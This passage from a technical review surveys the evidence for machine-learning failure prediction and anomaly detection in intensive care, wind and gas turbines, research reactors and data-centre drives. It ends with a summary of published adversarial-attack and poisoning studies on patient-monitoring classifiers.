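Their own study of DeepiCARS, VUNO's supervised predictor for intensive care, shows how much the choice of event can affect a result. They report an AUC of 0.959 for predicting cardiac arrest within 12 hours, using records from 30,487 admissions at a hospital that had not supplied training data. But 2,129 of the 2,782 events were deaths without attempted resuscitation, which can include patients whose doctors had already withdrawn treatment. For arrests where staff attempted resuscitation, the AUC was 0.870, still well above the 0.716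 of an updated version of NEWS.

Many of the warnings also came too early. When the threshold was set so that DeepiCARS raised no more alarms than the updated NEWS, its score had already crossed the threshold before the 12-hour period began in 54% of the admissions that ended in an arrest. The first crossing came a median of 72 hours before the arrest. A warning three days early may identify a very sick patient, but staff can't tell from it when to act. Gim and colleagues do not recommend a threshold for clinical use. Their study included a "confirmatory trial" with 214 patients, but this also used old records and assigned no treatment, so it did not test whether the system helps.

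### Randomised trials

Random assignment would solve many of these problems, but few randomised trials of warning systems exist, and the early ones were small. Boussina and colleagues cite a 142-patient trial in which a machine-learning sepsis alert reduced deaths and time in hospital. They also cite a small, single-centre randomised project in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff used the Epic score. That result is surprising given the score's poor accuracy in Michigan, and it suggests that the response to an alert can matter as much as the model behind it.

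A larger trial of VUNO's ward system, called VITAL-MD, is under way at several hospitals. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) gives the trial's protocol but no results. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of patients, such as wards, all begin with usual care and switch to the new system at different times, in random order. Researchers can then compare groups that have switched with groups that have not during the same months, which the San Diego study could not do.

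Some hospitals already rely on DeepCARS. *Early Physiological Changes Before Rapid Response Team Activation* describes one in Daegu, South Korea, where a nurse-led team responds to its alerts day and night. The autoencoders for ECGs and vital signs are not yet in hospital use. They have been tested only on stored recordings and five volunteers, which cannot show whether an anomaly detector trained on normal data would reduce alarm fatigue or save lives on a ward.

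## Turbines and power plants in operating data

Turbines usually fail more slowly than patients deteriorate. A worn bearing can take months to break, so an alarm may still be useful if it takes a day to confirm. Wind farms' supervisory control (SCADA) systems already store temperatures, speeds, wind and power output, typically as ten-minute averages. But most of these records are private, and few public ones list which faults occurred and when.

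### The CARE dataset and its score

*CARE to Compare* is an exception. It contains 89 years of readings from 36 turbines, five onshore in Portugal and 31 offshore in Germany. Researchers at Fraunhofer IEE, a German research institute, arranged the readings into 95 cases, each with a year of training data and a test period of 4 to 98 days. In 44 cases the test period leads up to a known fault, and in the other 51 the turbine ran normally.

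The offshore labels rely on service reports, operator feedback and analysis of the data. The creators had only a log of fault times for the Portuguese farm, so they estimated from the readings when each anomaly began. They consider it very unlikely that any offshore label starts too early, but some may start too late. A detector that noticed such a fault before its label began would lose points for a correct warning.

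The dataset comes with a score, also called CARE, which combines four parts.

| Part | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | F0.5 over single readings in the fault cases | 1 |
| Accuracy | Share of readings in the healthy cases that the detector leaves unflagged | 2 |
| Reliability | F0.5 over whole cases, each with or without an alarm | 1 |
| Earliness | Share of readings flagged before the fault, with less credit for late flags | 1 |

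F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives precision P more weight than recall R:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with those figures reversed scores 0.44. Coverage and accuracy exclude readings taken when the turbine's status already shows a stoppage or fault. Such readings are usually very easy to detect, and the operator already knows about the problem.

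For reliability, a counter like the EnergyFaultDetector's determines whether a case contains an alarm. The counter rises with each flagged reading and falls with each unflagged one, and it triggers the alarm when it reaches 72, which takes 12 hours of uninterrupted flags. A fault that pushes three quarters of the readings over the threshold triggers the alarm after about a day. A fault that affects fewer than half of them rarely does, because the counter keeps falling back.

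The final score is the weighted average of the four parts, with two exceptions. A detector that finds no anomalies scores zero, and one that flags more than half of the healthy readings scores only its accuracy. Because the score gives so much weight to healthy behaviour, a detector that never flagged a healthy reading and caught only one of the 44 faults would still score about 0.43.

In the original tests, flagging readings at random scored 0.5 and an autoencoder scored 0.66. The autoencoder recognised healthy operation well but flagged relatively few of the anomalous readings. For two of the farms, a second network predicted the reconstruction error to expect under the current conditions, and the detector flagged a reading only if the actual error exceeded that prediction by a set margin. The threshold therefore rises in conditions that the autoencoder always reconstructs poorly.

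The 0.66 may be too optimistic for new turbines. The autoencoder was tuned separately for each farm, and no turbines were kept aside for a final test. The limit of 72 was chosen because it worked best on the 95 cases.

*Trans GAN-WT* (Kang, 2026) reports a much higher figure, an average F1 of 96.1% on records from real wind turbines, for a network trained partly by competing against another network. This figure is not directly comparable to a CARE score, because F1 gives no extra credit for an early warning and can rise if the test data include obvious faults that the control system has already reported.

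### A re-test on separate turbines

In August 2026, *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, by Liu, Chen and Wang, reported a stricter test. Before comparing any detectors, they split the 36 turbines into 23 for choosing a method and its settings and 13, with 37 cases, for the final test. They still trained each detector on its own turbine's earlier healthy data, as it would be in service.

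They chose PCA, the linear technique that had done well on the benchmarks. They fitted it to at most 12,000 healthy readings, or 83 days, and set the threshold so that about 0.5% of up to 6,000 later healthy readings exceeded it. They mainly compared it with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a reading as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. A fixed version of the forest used the original study's assumption that 9% of the training readings were abnormal, and a tuned version used settings chosen on the 23 development turbines.

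| Detector | Faults caught, of 18 | False alarms, of 19 healthy cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed isolation forest | 13 | 17 | 0.252 |
| Tuned isolation forest | 12 | 9 | 0.542 |
| PCA, threshold from its own training data | 13 | 12 | 0.420 |
| PCA, threshold from later healthy data | 5 | 4 | 0.506 |
| Average of the three largest deviations | 7 | 4 | 0.544 |

The chosen PCA detector raised far fewer false alarms than the fixed isolation forest, but it missed 13 of the 18 faults. Much of the difference comes from setting the threshold on separate data. PCA fits its training data more closely than later data, so a threshold based on training errors is too low and healthy readings soon exceed it.

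The PCA detector's alarms also did little to distinguish faulty turbines from healthy ones. It raised an alarm in 28% of the fault cases and 21% of the healthy cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small test. The tuned isolation forest did somewhat better, with alarms in 67% of the fault cases and 47% of the healthy ones. The fixed version was more likely to raise an alarm on a healthy turbine than on a faulty one. If the test periods averaged 50 days, the PCA detector would raise about 150 false alarms a year on a farm of 100 turbines. With five real faults a year, as in the earlier example, it would catch one or two.

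The simplest detector in the table had the highest score. It uses the three sensors furthest from their healthy averages and ignores how the sensors relate to one another. Its lead over PCA could be due to chance, and so could the tuned isolation forest's lead over PCA. The only clear result of the planned comparison was that PCA scored higher than the fixed isolation forest.

Results also varied between farms. At the Portuguese farm, PCA correctly classified 99.9% of healthy readings but detected none of the five faults. It detected one of two faults at one German farm and four of 11 at the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a detector can get a respectable overall score while failing completely at one site. The score can also be lenient. Another of their detectors, based on expected temperatures and power output, scored 0.482 on the development turbines despite detecting only two of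 27 faults. In the final test it detected none and scored zero.

In the five fault cases where PCA flagged at least one reading during the labelled anomaly, the first flag came a median of 18 days before the fault. This is some evidence of early warning, and 18 days would often be enough time to plan a repair. However, a single flagged reading does not amount to an alarm, and operators would see many such flags on healthy turbines.

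These results do not show that PCA is worse than the autoencoder, which scored 0.66. The autoencoder's score covers all 95 cases, including those from the farms used to tune it, while the PCA score covers 37 cases from turbines that were not used to choose the method. Liu and colleagues also used a later version of the dataset, with 45 fault cases and 50 healthy ones, and wrote their own code for the score. They did not test a deep model, so a comparison of the two methods under the same conditions is still missing.

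### Four years of data from an offshore farm

Choosing healthy training data is difficult even with good records. In *Clustering algorithms for multivariate wind farm SCADA data filtering*, Italiano, Pettas and colleagues (2026) compared automatic and manual filtering of data from three offshore turbines. Field tests had left many abnormal readings that were not obvious in the data.

Vervlimmeren, Chesterman and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable SCADA-driven failure prediction for offshore wind turbines*, had to make this choice for a farm of more than 20 large turbines off the Dutch and Belgian coasts. Over about four years, bearings caused eight gearbox failures there, and short circuits caused five generator failures. The researchers excluded the four or six months (depending on the farm) before each major failure, the 180 days after it, and the six hours on either side of any forced shutdown.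 They trained on the first 3,000 healthy hours from each turbine. That is only 125 days, so it can't cover every season as the year of data in CARE does.

Their autoencoder rebuilt healthy temperatures accurately, with an average error of about 0.4 °C. To see whether errors grew before failures, they divided the average error in unhealthy periods by the average error in healthy ones. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

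| Model | Average ratio | Ratio for the best signal |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| Gearbox | 1.08 | 1.21 |

The average gearbox ratio corresponds to an extra error of only about 0.03 °C. Vervlimmeren and colleagues consider the best signal more relevant, because perhaps only one of the five gearbox temperatures responds to a given problem. That is plausible, but an operator would have to know in advance which one to rely on. The ratios could also understate the model's performance, since a period counted as unhealthy may include months before the damage began.

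The amount of warning varied widely between failures. In two of the three plotted generator failures, temperatures rose well above the predicted values several months beforehand. In the third, a clear peak appeared only a couple of days before the failure.

The autoencoder produced more than 320 series of hourly anomaly scores, far too many for people to review. Most of the anomalies were unrelated to an impending generator or gearbox failure, so Vervlimmeren and colleagues built a filter that compares each turbine with the rest of the farm. They assumed that most turbines are healthy at any given time. For each temperature signal, the filter summarises a turbine's anomaly scores over windows of 1, 5, 10 and 20 days and measures how far the results are from the farm's median. Their preferred version keeps a turbine's scores only when this distance is among the largest 5% at that moment.

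The filter removed up to 65% of the anomaly scores. Unlike delay-timers, it can prevent false alarms during a long heatwave. Heat affects the whole farm, so the median rises too and no turbine stands out. For the same reason, the filter could hide a fault that develops in most of the turbines at once, such as one caused by a shared design flaw.

The filter has other drawbacks. Before filtering, individual signals had given warning of a failure on 30 occasions, and at least 22 of these warnings remained equally good afterwards. The other eight had already been marginal, and every failure was still predicted by at least one signal. But in a farm of about 20 turbines, keeping the top 5% means that roughly one turbine per signal passes the filter at any moment, even if all of them are healthy. The windows are also centred on each moment, so the 20-day window needs ten days of later readings.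 A live system would have to wait for them or use only past data.

A 65% cut is also modest compared with the scale of the problem, since it would still leave about 1,840 of the 5,256 yearly false alarms in the earlier example. Vervlimmeren and colleagues did not set a final alarm rule, so their study has no recall or false-alarm rate to compare with those from CARE.

Other researchers simulate whole wind farms. *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of seven floating turbines and cites the lack of open data from several sites as an obstacle to fair comparison. The simulated faults last 10 to 50 seconds and affect sensors and controls. Ten-minute averages would largely smooth out such faults, so this kind of test provides little evidence about slow wear in a gearbox.

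### Gas turbines

Gas turbines run under more tightly controlled conditions than wind turbines, but their faults are just as hard to study. *Kalman Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Fault Detection in Combined Cycle Gas Turbines* (Belay, Bernardino and colleagues, 2026) studies combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. Labelled fault data is scarce there because faults are rare, and because of confidentiality and cost.

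Belay and colleagues simulated leaks in an offshore plant and trained a supervised model to recognise them from a few examples. The model represents each condition, such as healthy or leaking, by the average of its examples and assigns a new reading to the nearest average. With few examples, the averages fluctuate during training, so the researchers smoothed them with a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a quantity from noisy measurements. The method beat others that learn from few examples, but only on simulated leaks.

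In *On Accurate and Reliable Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Combustors*, Yan and Yu (2019) applied deep learning at General Electric (GE) to the pattern of exhaust temperatures in real gas turbines. Engineers use this pattern to check the combustors, the chambers where fuel burns.

*Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions* (2019) used a fleet of 112 gas turbines. Twelve had a fault in a stator vane, a stationary blade that guides the flow of air. Experts found no fault in the other 100, so the researchers assumed that these were healthy. They counted a fault as detected if the detector crossed its threshold at least once after the date an expert found it. They ignored the month before that date because nobody knew when the damage had begun. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain labels, but it tests whether a detector can confirm a known fault, not whether it could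 have given an earlier warning.

A large dataset can still contain very little evidence about faults. *Improving Anomaly Detection in Industrial Time Series* (2025) used 1,124,820 data points with 70 variables from a turbine that supplies an industrial plant. The data contain one confirmed anomaly, which lasted from 11 to 17 August 2024. The researchers trained supervised models, so every example of a fault, whether used for training or testing, came from that week. Good results would therefore show only that a model can recognise more of the same event, not that it would recognise a new one.

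### Results from monitoring centres

Manufacturers and operators run centres where engineers monitor many machines remotely. These centres could supply the most useful evidence because their staff know which alarms led to repairs, but few detailed results appear to be public.

The manufacturer GE (2015) reported that its centre in Atlanta monitored more than 1,500 gas turbines and generators, and that more than 50 engineers there analysed over 35,000 alarms a year. That is about 23 alarms per machine and 700 for each engineer, or roughly three per working day, which people can realistically investigate. GE estimated that the centre's insights had saved customers $70 million in 2014, or about $2,000 per alarm. However, GE was promoting its own service, and the announcement does not include the number of false alarms or missed faults. The figures also cover the whole centre, so they are not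 evidence for deep detectors in particular.

More recent papers describe the difficulties of deploying neural networks. *Anomaly Detection for Fleets of Industrial Equipment Utilizing Machine Learning* covers the move from trial designs to monitoring gas turbines around the world, and includes models that never became good enough for production. In *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults*, Ameri, Montana and colleagues worked on aircraft engines at Rolls-Royce and the University of Sheffield. They aimed to reduce manual recalibration and high false alarm rates. Benchmark scores only partly reflect the burden of false alarms and don't measure recalibration work.

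### Why most reactor studies use simulators

Faults are rare in nuclear reactors, and researchers cannot cause accidents in a working plant to collect data. With a simulator, they can generate as many accidents as they want, with exact labels. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) notes that real reactor datasets are hard to find and that most nuclear studies use simulated data, which are often nearly perfect.

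Real signals contain noise, gaps and outliers, and two operators may handle the same situation differently, as Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) point out in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*. Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, cite a detector whose F1 on simulated power-plant data fell from 100% to 94.6% when researchers added artificial noise.

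### Locating a faulty sensor at PUR-1

Vasili and colleagues wanted a detector that would identify which sensor was wrong and for how long. They worked with real signals from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. Its instruments and controls are fully digital, and researchers can collect more than 2,000 measurements from it every second.

An ordinary autoencoder often can't do this, because it rebuilds every reading from a shared code, and one abnormal reading can distort the reconstruction of the others. In the earlier three-sensor turbine example, the hot bearing had an error of 1.0 and the power reading had an error of −0.8, so an engineer could not have told from the errors alone which to check.

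Vasili and colleagues added two attention mechanisms, parts of a network that learn how much weight to give each input. One weights the sensors and the other weights moments in time. They trained the network on about 14 hours of normal operation, using four radiation detectors and two measures of the reactor's neutrons. They then inserted artificial faults into 300 seconds of real readings. The faults resembled irregularities seen at the reactor.

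When one radiation detector drifted slowly, the network gave that sensor a higher weight than the others. The drifting sensor's weights over time averaged about 0.145, compared with about 0.17 for the unaltered sensors. With a 50-second spike, the weights over time also showed when the fault occurred, apart from errors in the first three seconds and the last two. The method still identified the affected sensors when several faults overlapped, but the weights did not reliably show how long each fault lasted. In one 20-second window, a sensor that was wrong for four seconds received a higher weight than one that was wrong for about ten.

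The network missed part of one inserted fault, when the false readings from the detector above the reactor pool were slightly high and the neutron count was also high. Radiation at the pool rises with reactor power, so this combination was plausible. The network flagged similar readings when power was low. A faulty sensor can therefore go undetected if its error happens to follow a healthy pattern, as the theory of autoencoders predicts.

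These results show that the method can work on real background signals, but the faults were artificial and the five-minute test was too short to show how often the detector would raise false alarms over months of operation. PUR-1 produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat, far less than a commercial power reactor. The same group has also used the reactor to study signals that an attacker has falsified.

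### Real anomalies at SAFARI-1

Kgolobe and colleagues worked with real anomalies, though these were measurement mistakes rather than reactor faults. At SAFARI-1, a 20-megawatt research reactor in South Africa, staff insert copper wires into the core by hand at the start of each operating cycle. The radioactivity that builds up along a wire shows how neutrons are distributed over the height of the core. A badly inserted wire gives a distorted profile, which could mislead those making decisions about the reactor.

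Experts examined profiles from 92 cycles between 2009 and 2024. At each of the four positions used to test the autoencoders, the experts judged 16 to 31 of the 92 profiles abnormal. Kgolobe and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each position on 51 to 66 normal profiles, which is very few for a deep network. The autoencoders worked better near the centre of the core than at its edge, where measurements are noisier.

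Kgolobe and colleagues set each threshold where it gave the best F1 on profiles that the experts had already labelled, so the results may overstate how well the method would work on future profiles. They also tried codes of 360, 450 and 720 numbers for an input of 540. A code of 720 is larger than the input, so it could let the autoencoder copy the input, distortions included, which could also affect how well the method works on future profiles.

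## Hard drives and solid-state drives in data centres

Data centres have far more failures to learn from than hospitals or power plants. Backblaze, a cloud-storage company, has published daily records of its drives since 2013. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analyses 504,624 of its hard drives, which had 31,881 failures, compared with 44 in the CARE wind-turbine dataset.

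Failures are still a tiny share of the data. Backblaze gives a failure rate of 1.36% for 2025, or about 37 failures per million drive-days (a drive-day is one drive running for one day). The rate rose to about 47 per million in the second quarter of 2026, for which *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures in 31.6 million drive-days. In a fleet of 354,415 drives, that is about 16 failures a day. A predictor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy drives each day would raise about 354 false alarms daily.

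### What drives record and what counts as a failure

Drives record data about their own health, known as SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology) data. These include hours of operation, temperature, read errors, and "reallocated sectors", small areas of the disk that the drive has replaced with spares. Backblaze's files contained 40 SMART attributes in 2013 and 93 by the end of 2024, but manufacturers report different attributes and encode them differently.

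According to Backblaze's report for the third quarter of 2025, a drive counts as failed when it disappears from the daily records, unless it comes back or a work ticket shows another reason. This can produce what the company calls "cosmetic" failures. One Toshiba model had an annualised failure rate of 16.95% that quarter because staff had pulled drives to update their firmware, and the rate fell to 4.14% in the next quarter. Conversely, Backblaze (2026) acknowledges that it has probably under-reported drives that fail on their first day, because they never enter the records.

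Backblaze staff also remove drives that seem about to fail, and these removals count as failures. They look mainly for read errors that the drive can't correct, which also show up in SMART data. A predictor trained on these records may therefore partly learn Backblaze's replacement policy.

### How hard drives and solid-state drives differ

Hard drives store data on spinning disks, while solid-state drives (SSDs) use memory chips and have no moving parts. In *The Life and Death of SSDs and HDDs*, Pinciroli, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared about 100,000 Backblaze hard drives from one manufacturer with about 30,000 SSDs from a Google data centre, using six years of records for each.

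About 11% of the SSDs and 7% of the hard drives failed at least once. The two groups came from different companies, and the SSDs were three old models from one manufacturer, so the difference does not show that SSDs are less reliable in general. *KORAL* (Akewar, Madireddy and colleagues, 2026) cites annual SSD failure rates of about 1% for early 2023, which is lower than Backblaze's usual rate for hard drives.

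A quarter of the SSD failures occurred in the first 90 days of use, and 15% in the first 30. Pinciroli and colleagues checked whether operators were running heavy test workloads on new drives, but new drives handled less data than older ones. They concluded that manufacturing faults missed by testing caused the early failures. Wear seemed to matter little. The manufacturer rated the SSDs for 3,000 cycles of writing and erasing, and almost 98% of failures happened before 1,500.

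Hard drives had no such early peak. Among drives whose heads had spent more than 40,000 hours in position over the disks, 17% failed. Reaching 40,000 hours takes more than four and a half years, so these drives were also older than average, and age or drive model could explain some of the difference in failure rate.

Pinciroli and colleagues got their best predictions from random forests, which combine many decision trees. Accuracy improved when they trained separate models for young and old SSDs, and for hard drives with few and many head hours. They found no evidence that a simple threshold had triggered the replacements. Backblaze later described a program on some of its hardware that cuts off access to a drive with too many read errors, which suggests that thresholds do contribute to replacements there.

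### Failures without a warning

In 2007, the Google researchers Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso reported that many hard drives fail without any warning in their SMART counters. The Backblaze records show the same problem. Amer and Long count a drive as "warned" from the first day that any of five error counters rises above zero. By this measure, 23.8% of the failed drives never had a warning, and another 2.7% had their first one on the day they failed. Similarly, 26% of SSD failures in the Google data came without any serious errors or bad blocks of memory beforehand.

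The warning is still useful, because drives with one failed at a rate of 16.3% a year, compared with 0.40% for drives without one. Part of this gap exists because Backblaze removes drives with errors. Predicting failures further ahead is harder, since only 39% of failures were on drives that already had a warning on 1 January of the year they failed.

Amer and Long tested what different kinds of information add to forecasts for drives already in service. They used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

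| Information used | AUC, failure within a year | AUC, failure within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Drive model and age | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus whether the drive has a warning | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees with monthly SMART records | 0.74 | 0.83 |

A single yes-or-no warning provides most of the improvement. The boosted trees gave clearly better probabilities for individual drives, but they predicted 19% too many failures over a year and 22% too many over 90 days. Operators could use them to choose which drives to inspect, but would order too many spares if they relied on the predicted totals.

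Temperature and the number of times a drive had been switched on added little predictive value beyond the error counters. The time since the first warning helped more. Drives failed at an annual rate of 86% in the first 30 days after a warning, but at 5.7% once they had survived two years after it.

### Real failures, healthy drives and synthetic failures

Wheat and colleagues found that training on failures becomes worthwhile at around 30 to 50 examples, and Backblaze has hundreds of times as many failures. This favours supervised models, such as the random forests and boosted trees above.

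One-class detectors, which learn only from healthy drives, make more sense for a new drive model. By the end of March 2026, for example, Backblaze had 3,604 drives of a new 26-terabyte Western Digital model and had recorded only five failures of that model. A supervised detector would have to rely mostly on failures of other drive models, while an anomaly detector could learn what is normal for the new one. However, Akewar and colleagues note that autoencoders and similar detectors often produce scores that give operators little guidance. Their system gives a language model a drive's records and findings from published research, so that it can explain the likely problem and recommend a response.

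The SMART warning is a very simple anomaly detector, since it flags any drive whose error counters are no longer at their normal value of zero. Data centres should use a deep one-class detector only if it outperforms the SMART warning.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can also create artificial failures. One network generates records of failing drives while a second is trained to classify records as real or generated, and training continues until the second can no longer distinguish them reliably. Pinciroli and colleagues had about 10,000 healthy records for every faulty one, so fully balancing the classes would take about 10,000 artificial failures for each real one.

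Those artificial records would add variety but little new information, because the generator is trained on the same failures as the classifier would be. The generator also can't solve the problem of drives that fail without warning. About a quarter of failed drives had clean error counters, so a faithful generator would produce many clean records labelled "failed", and training on them could make the classifier flag healthy drives. A classifier trained on balanced data will also greatly overestimate the chance of failure unless someone corrects its probabilities for the real failure rate.

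### Adversarial perturbations as a training aid

The gradient-sign formula offers another way to get more training data from each real failure. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training networks on altered inputs as well as the originals, and by 2018 researchers were using this idea to predict failures from few examples.

At each step, the training program takes the record x of a failed drive and finds the small change that most increases the model's loss L, which usually means making the drive look healthier. It keeps the label y, "failed", and adjusts the model's weights to reduce

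L(x, y) + λL(x + ε·sign(∇L), y)

where ε is the size of the change and λ sets how much the altered record counts.

Suppose a model doubles a drive's scaled count of reallocated sectors, adds its scaled count of unreadable sectors, and predicts failure if the total exceeds 1. A failed drive with counts of 0.3 and 0.5 scores 1.1, so the model classifies it correctly. Lowering both counts by 0.1 reduces the score to 0.8, and the model misses the failure. Training on the altered record helps the model recognise both versions. Each failure then covers a small region instead of a single point, which makes it harder for the model to memorise a few examples, but healthy drives in that region are more likely to cause false alarms.

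This is a training aid, not a test against an attacker, because the developer alters the records to improve accuracy on unaltered ones. The altered records may be physically impossible, since a drive can't reallocate a fraction of a sector. A security test would have to specify which SMART readings an attacker could change, then measure how many failures the finished model missed when the attacker changed them.

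### Why random splits inflate results

Mohapatra, Coursey and Sengupta (2023), in *Large-scale End-of-Life Prediction of Hard Disks in Distributed Datacenters*, trained a recurrent network to predict how many days a drive has left. They used ten years of Backblaze data on Seagate drives and chose a window of 25 daily records. The typical error, apparently in days, was 0.83 in training and 0.86 in testing.

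That is remarkably accurate, given that about a quarter of failures come without a warning in the main error counters. Similar errors in training and testing can mean that a model works well on new drives or that the two sets of data overlap. A drive that runs for three years leaves more than 1,000 daily records, most of them nearly identical to the ones before and after. If researchers split these at random, the model may be trained on a drive with 30,000 hours of operation and ten days left, then tested on the same drive at 30,024 hours. It can then predict nine days without having learned anything about why drives fail. Mohapatra and colleagues selected hours of operation as an input, so a test of this kind must keep all of a drive's records in the same set.

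They also filled gaps in the 2013 records by drawing straight lines between known readings. This uses later readings, which a live system would not have. The number of days left is known only for drives that failed, so the error does not measure how many healthy drives the model would flag.

Even when no drive appears in both the training and test data, a test can be misleading if the models train on records from the test period. Amer and Long trained their models on earlier records and tested them on nine successive later years. Every forecasting method in their year-by-year comparison overestimated failures, by at least 39% in 2018 and by a factor of almost two or more in 2020. A random split would have put some 2020 records in the training data, from which the models could have learned that fewer drives failed that year. Even these tests may be slightly optimistic, because Amer and Long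 looked at the results for the later years while developing their models.

### How predictors age

Drive fleets change constantly, so a predictor can become outdated even if its code and weights stay the same. A rule that flagged every drive that already had a warning on 1 January would have caught 17% of failures in 2017 and 48% in 2025.

A warning also means different things on different manufacturers' drives. Two of the five counters that Amer and Long used are almost never above zero except on Seagate drives. Warnings preceded 80% of Seagate failures but only 64% of Toshiba failures. Tom's Hardware's *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable* reports that Seagate and Toshiba drives fail at roughly twice the rate of WD and HGST drives.

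Failure predictions can be extremely inaccurate for new drive models. One of Amer and Long's methods estimated a separate wear-out curve for each model, and it predicted about 4.5 million failures for 2019, when 2,048 occurred. Nearly all of the predicted failures were for a single Toshiba model, which had nine failures that year. The method had estimated that model's curve from only eight earlier failures.

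The failure rates of older drives also change. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, failures in the Backblaze fleet rose from 1,030 to 1,498. Based on counts in the two quarterly reports, three models with average ages between five and a half and nine years accounted for just over half of the increase. The annualised failure rate of one of them, a 12-terabyte HGST model, rose from 3.98% to 7.63% over the same period.

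### When a needless replacement is worth it

A false alarm can lead an operator to replace a healthy drive or move its data unnecessarily. A missed failure can do much more harm, but usually not if the data are stored redundantly. Backblaze (2026) argues that trying to eliminate all hardware failures would be imprudent, because its software largely prevents data loss.

Let p be the share of flagged drives that would really fail, F the cost of a needless replacement, and M the extra cost of a failure that nobody anticipated. Replacing every flagged drive is worthwhile if

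pM > (1 − p)F

In Amer and Long's data, 103,347 drives already had a simple SMART warning across eight yearly forecasts, and 8,661 of them failed within a year. Replacing every drive with a warning would have caught 42% of the year's failures with a precision of 8.4%. The operator would have replaced about 11 healthy drives for each failure caught, so the policy would save money only if a missed failure cost at least 11 times as much as a needless replacement.

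Missing the failure of one drive in a redundant system seems unlikely to be much worse than replacing the drive early. A missed failure mostly means buying a new drive and rebuilding its data from the others, and a planned replacement involves much of the same work. Missing a failure could easily be much worse if the drive holds the only copy of something important.

Redundancy offers less protection when several drives fail before the system can rebuild the data. In a simulated group of drives, Amer and Long found that changing the drive model altered the estimated risk of data loss by a factor of about 10,000, and that shared causes of failure could also raise it greatly. The Backblaze records do not show how often drives in the same group fail together. Still, an operator has good reason to accept more false alarms in a group that has already lost a drive.

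Operators can also respond to an alarm without replacing anything. When Backblaze found two mechanical problems in one drive model, it stopped uploading new data to the affected storage groups and power-cycled them less often while it investigated. Such responses cost less than replacing drives, which lowers F and makes a predictor with many false alarms more useful.

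## Attack experiments on patient-monitoring models

The hospital studies described earlier tested models on genuine data. Other researchers have deliberately altered stored patient recordings and measured how a model's output changed. Most of these experiments attack supervised models, which diagnose a condition or predict a future reading, and few attack anomaly detectors.

### Small changes to heart recordings

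In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying short ECGs. It sorts recordings of 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise, with an accuracy of 88% on the three rhythm classes. The attack was white-box and could change every point in a recording.

A standard gradient attack left square steps in the signal that a heart could not produce, so Han and colleagues smoothed their tiny changes over neighbouring points. *SCAR* (2025), another study of ECG attacks, gives 10 microvolts as an example of the limits researchers set on the size of such changes, about 1% of the height of the main spike in a typical heartbeat.

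After the attack, the network gave a different diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the aim was to make the network report a normal rhythm, an error that could raise their risk of stroke.

Two specialists compared 250 altered ECGs with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 still showed the same diagnosis. They also tried to tell the altered ECG from the original in 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with the standard attack but only 62% with the smooth one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A doctor in practice would find this even harder without the original for comparison. *ECGadv* (2019) reports a smaller test in which cardiologists gave 12 recordings and their altered versions the same labels.

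Real electronics add noise, which could spoil such a precise change. When Han and colleagues added a little random noise to the altered recordings and smoothed the result, 87.6% of them could still fool the network. This was still a simulation. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) points out that earlier ECG attacks existed only in software, and that noise had made attacks through real sensors difficult. *CPR* (2025) calls smooth changes a severe threat and notes that filters designed to clean up a signal often fail against changes that resemble real heart activity.

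### A simulated system of eight devices

A patient may wear several sensors, and an attacker may reach more than one. In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems*, Newaz, Haque and colleagues (2020) simulated a system that combines readings from eight devices, including a glucose meter and a blood-oxygen sensor. Its classifier assigns the patient to one of 11 states, such as high blood pressure, sleep or stroke. They used 17,000 records, 30% of them for testing.

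| Attacker | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Decision tree | 90.2% | 57.9% |
| White-box | Neural network | 85.1% | 61.0% |
| White-box, gradient method | Logistic regression | 88.1% | 85.1% |
| Black-box | Random forest | 90.2% | 77.9% |

The table can't show how much an attacker gains from knowing a model's internals, because the attacks used different methods against different classifiers. Newaz and colleagues classify the two most damaging attacks as white-box, but both used a method that needs only the model's decisions. Forcing a particular wrong answer was much harder than causing any error, and succeeded at most 20.4% of the time.

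They also tested poisoning the training data. Altering 30% of the records cut accuracy by 27 to 28 percentage points for three of the classifiers but by only 2 for the random forest. Few attackers could change that much of a hospital's data. With 10% of the records altered, accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points.

The simulated patients may not be realistic. The vital signs came from separate public databases, so a single record probably combines readings from different people. The records may therefore lack the relationships between vital signs that could expose a false reading in a real patient.

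### False glucose readings

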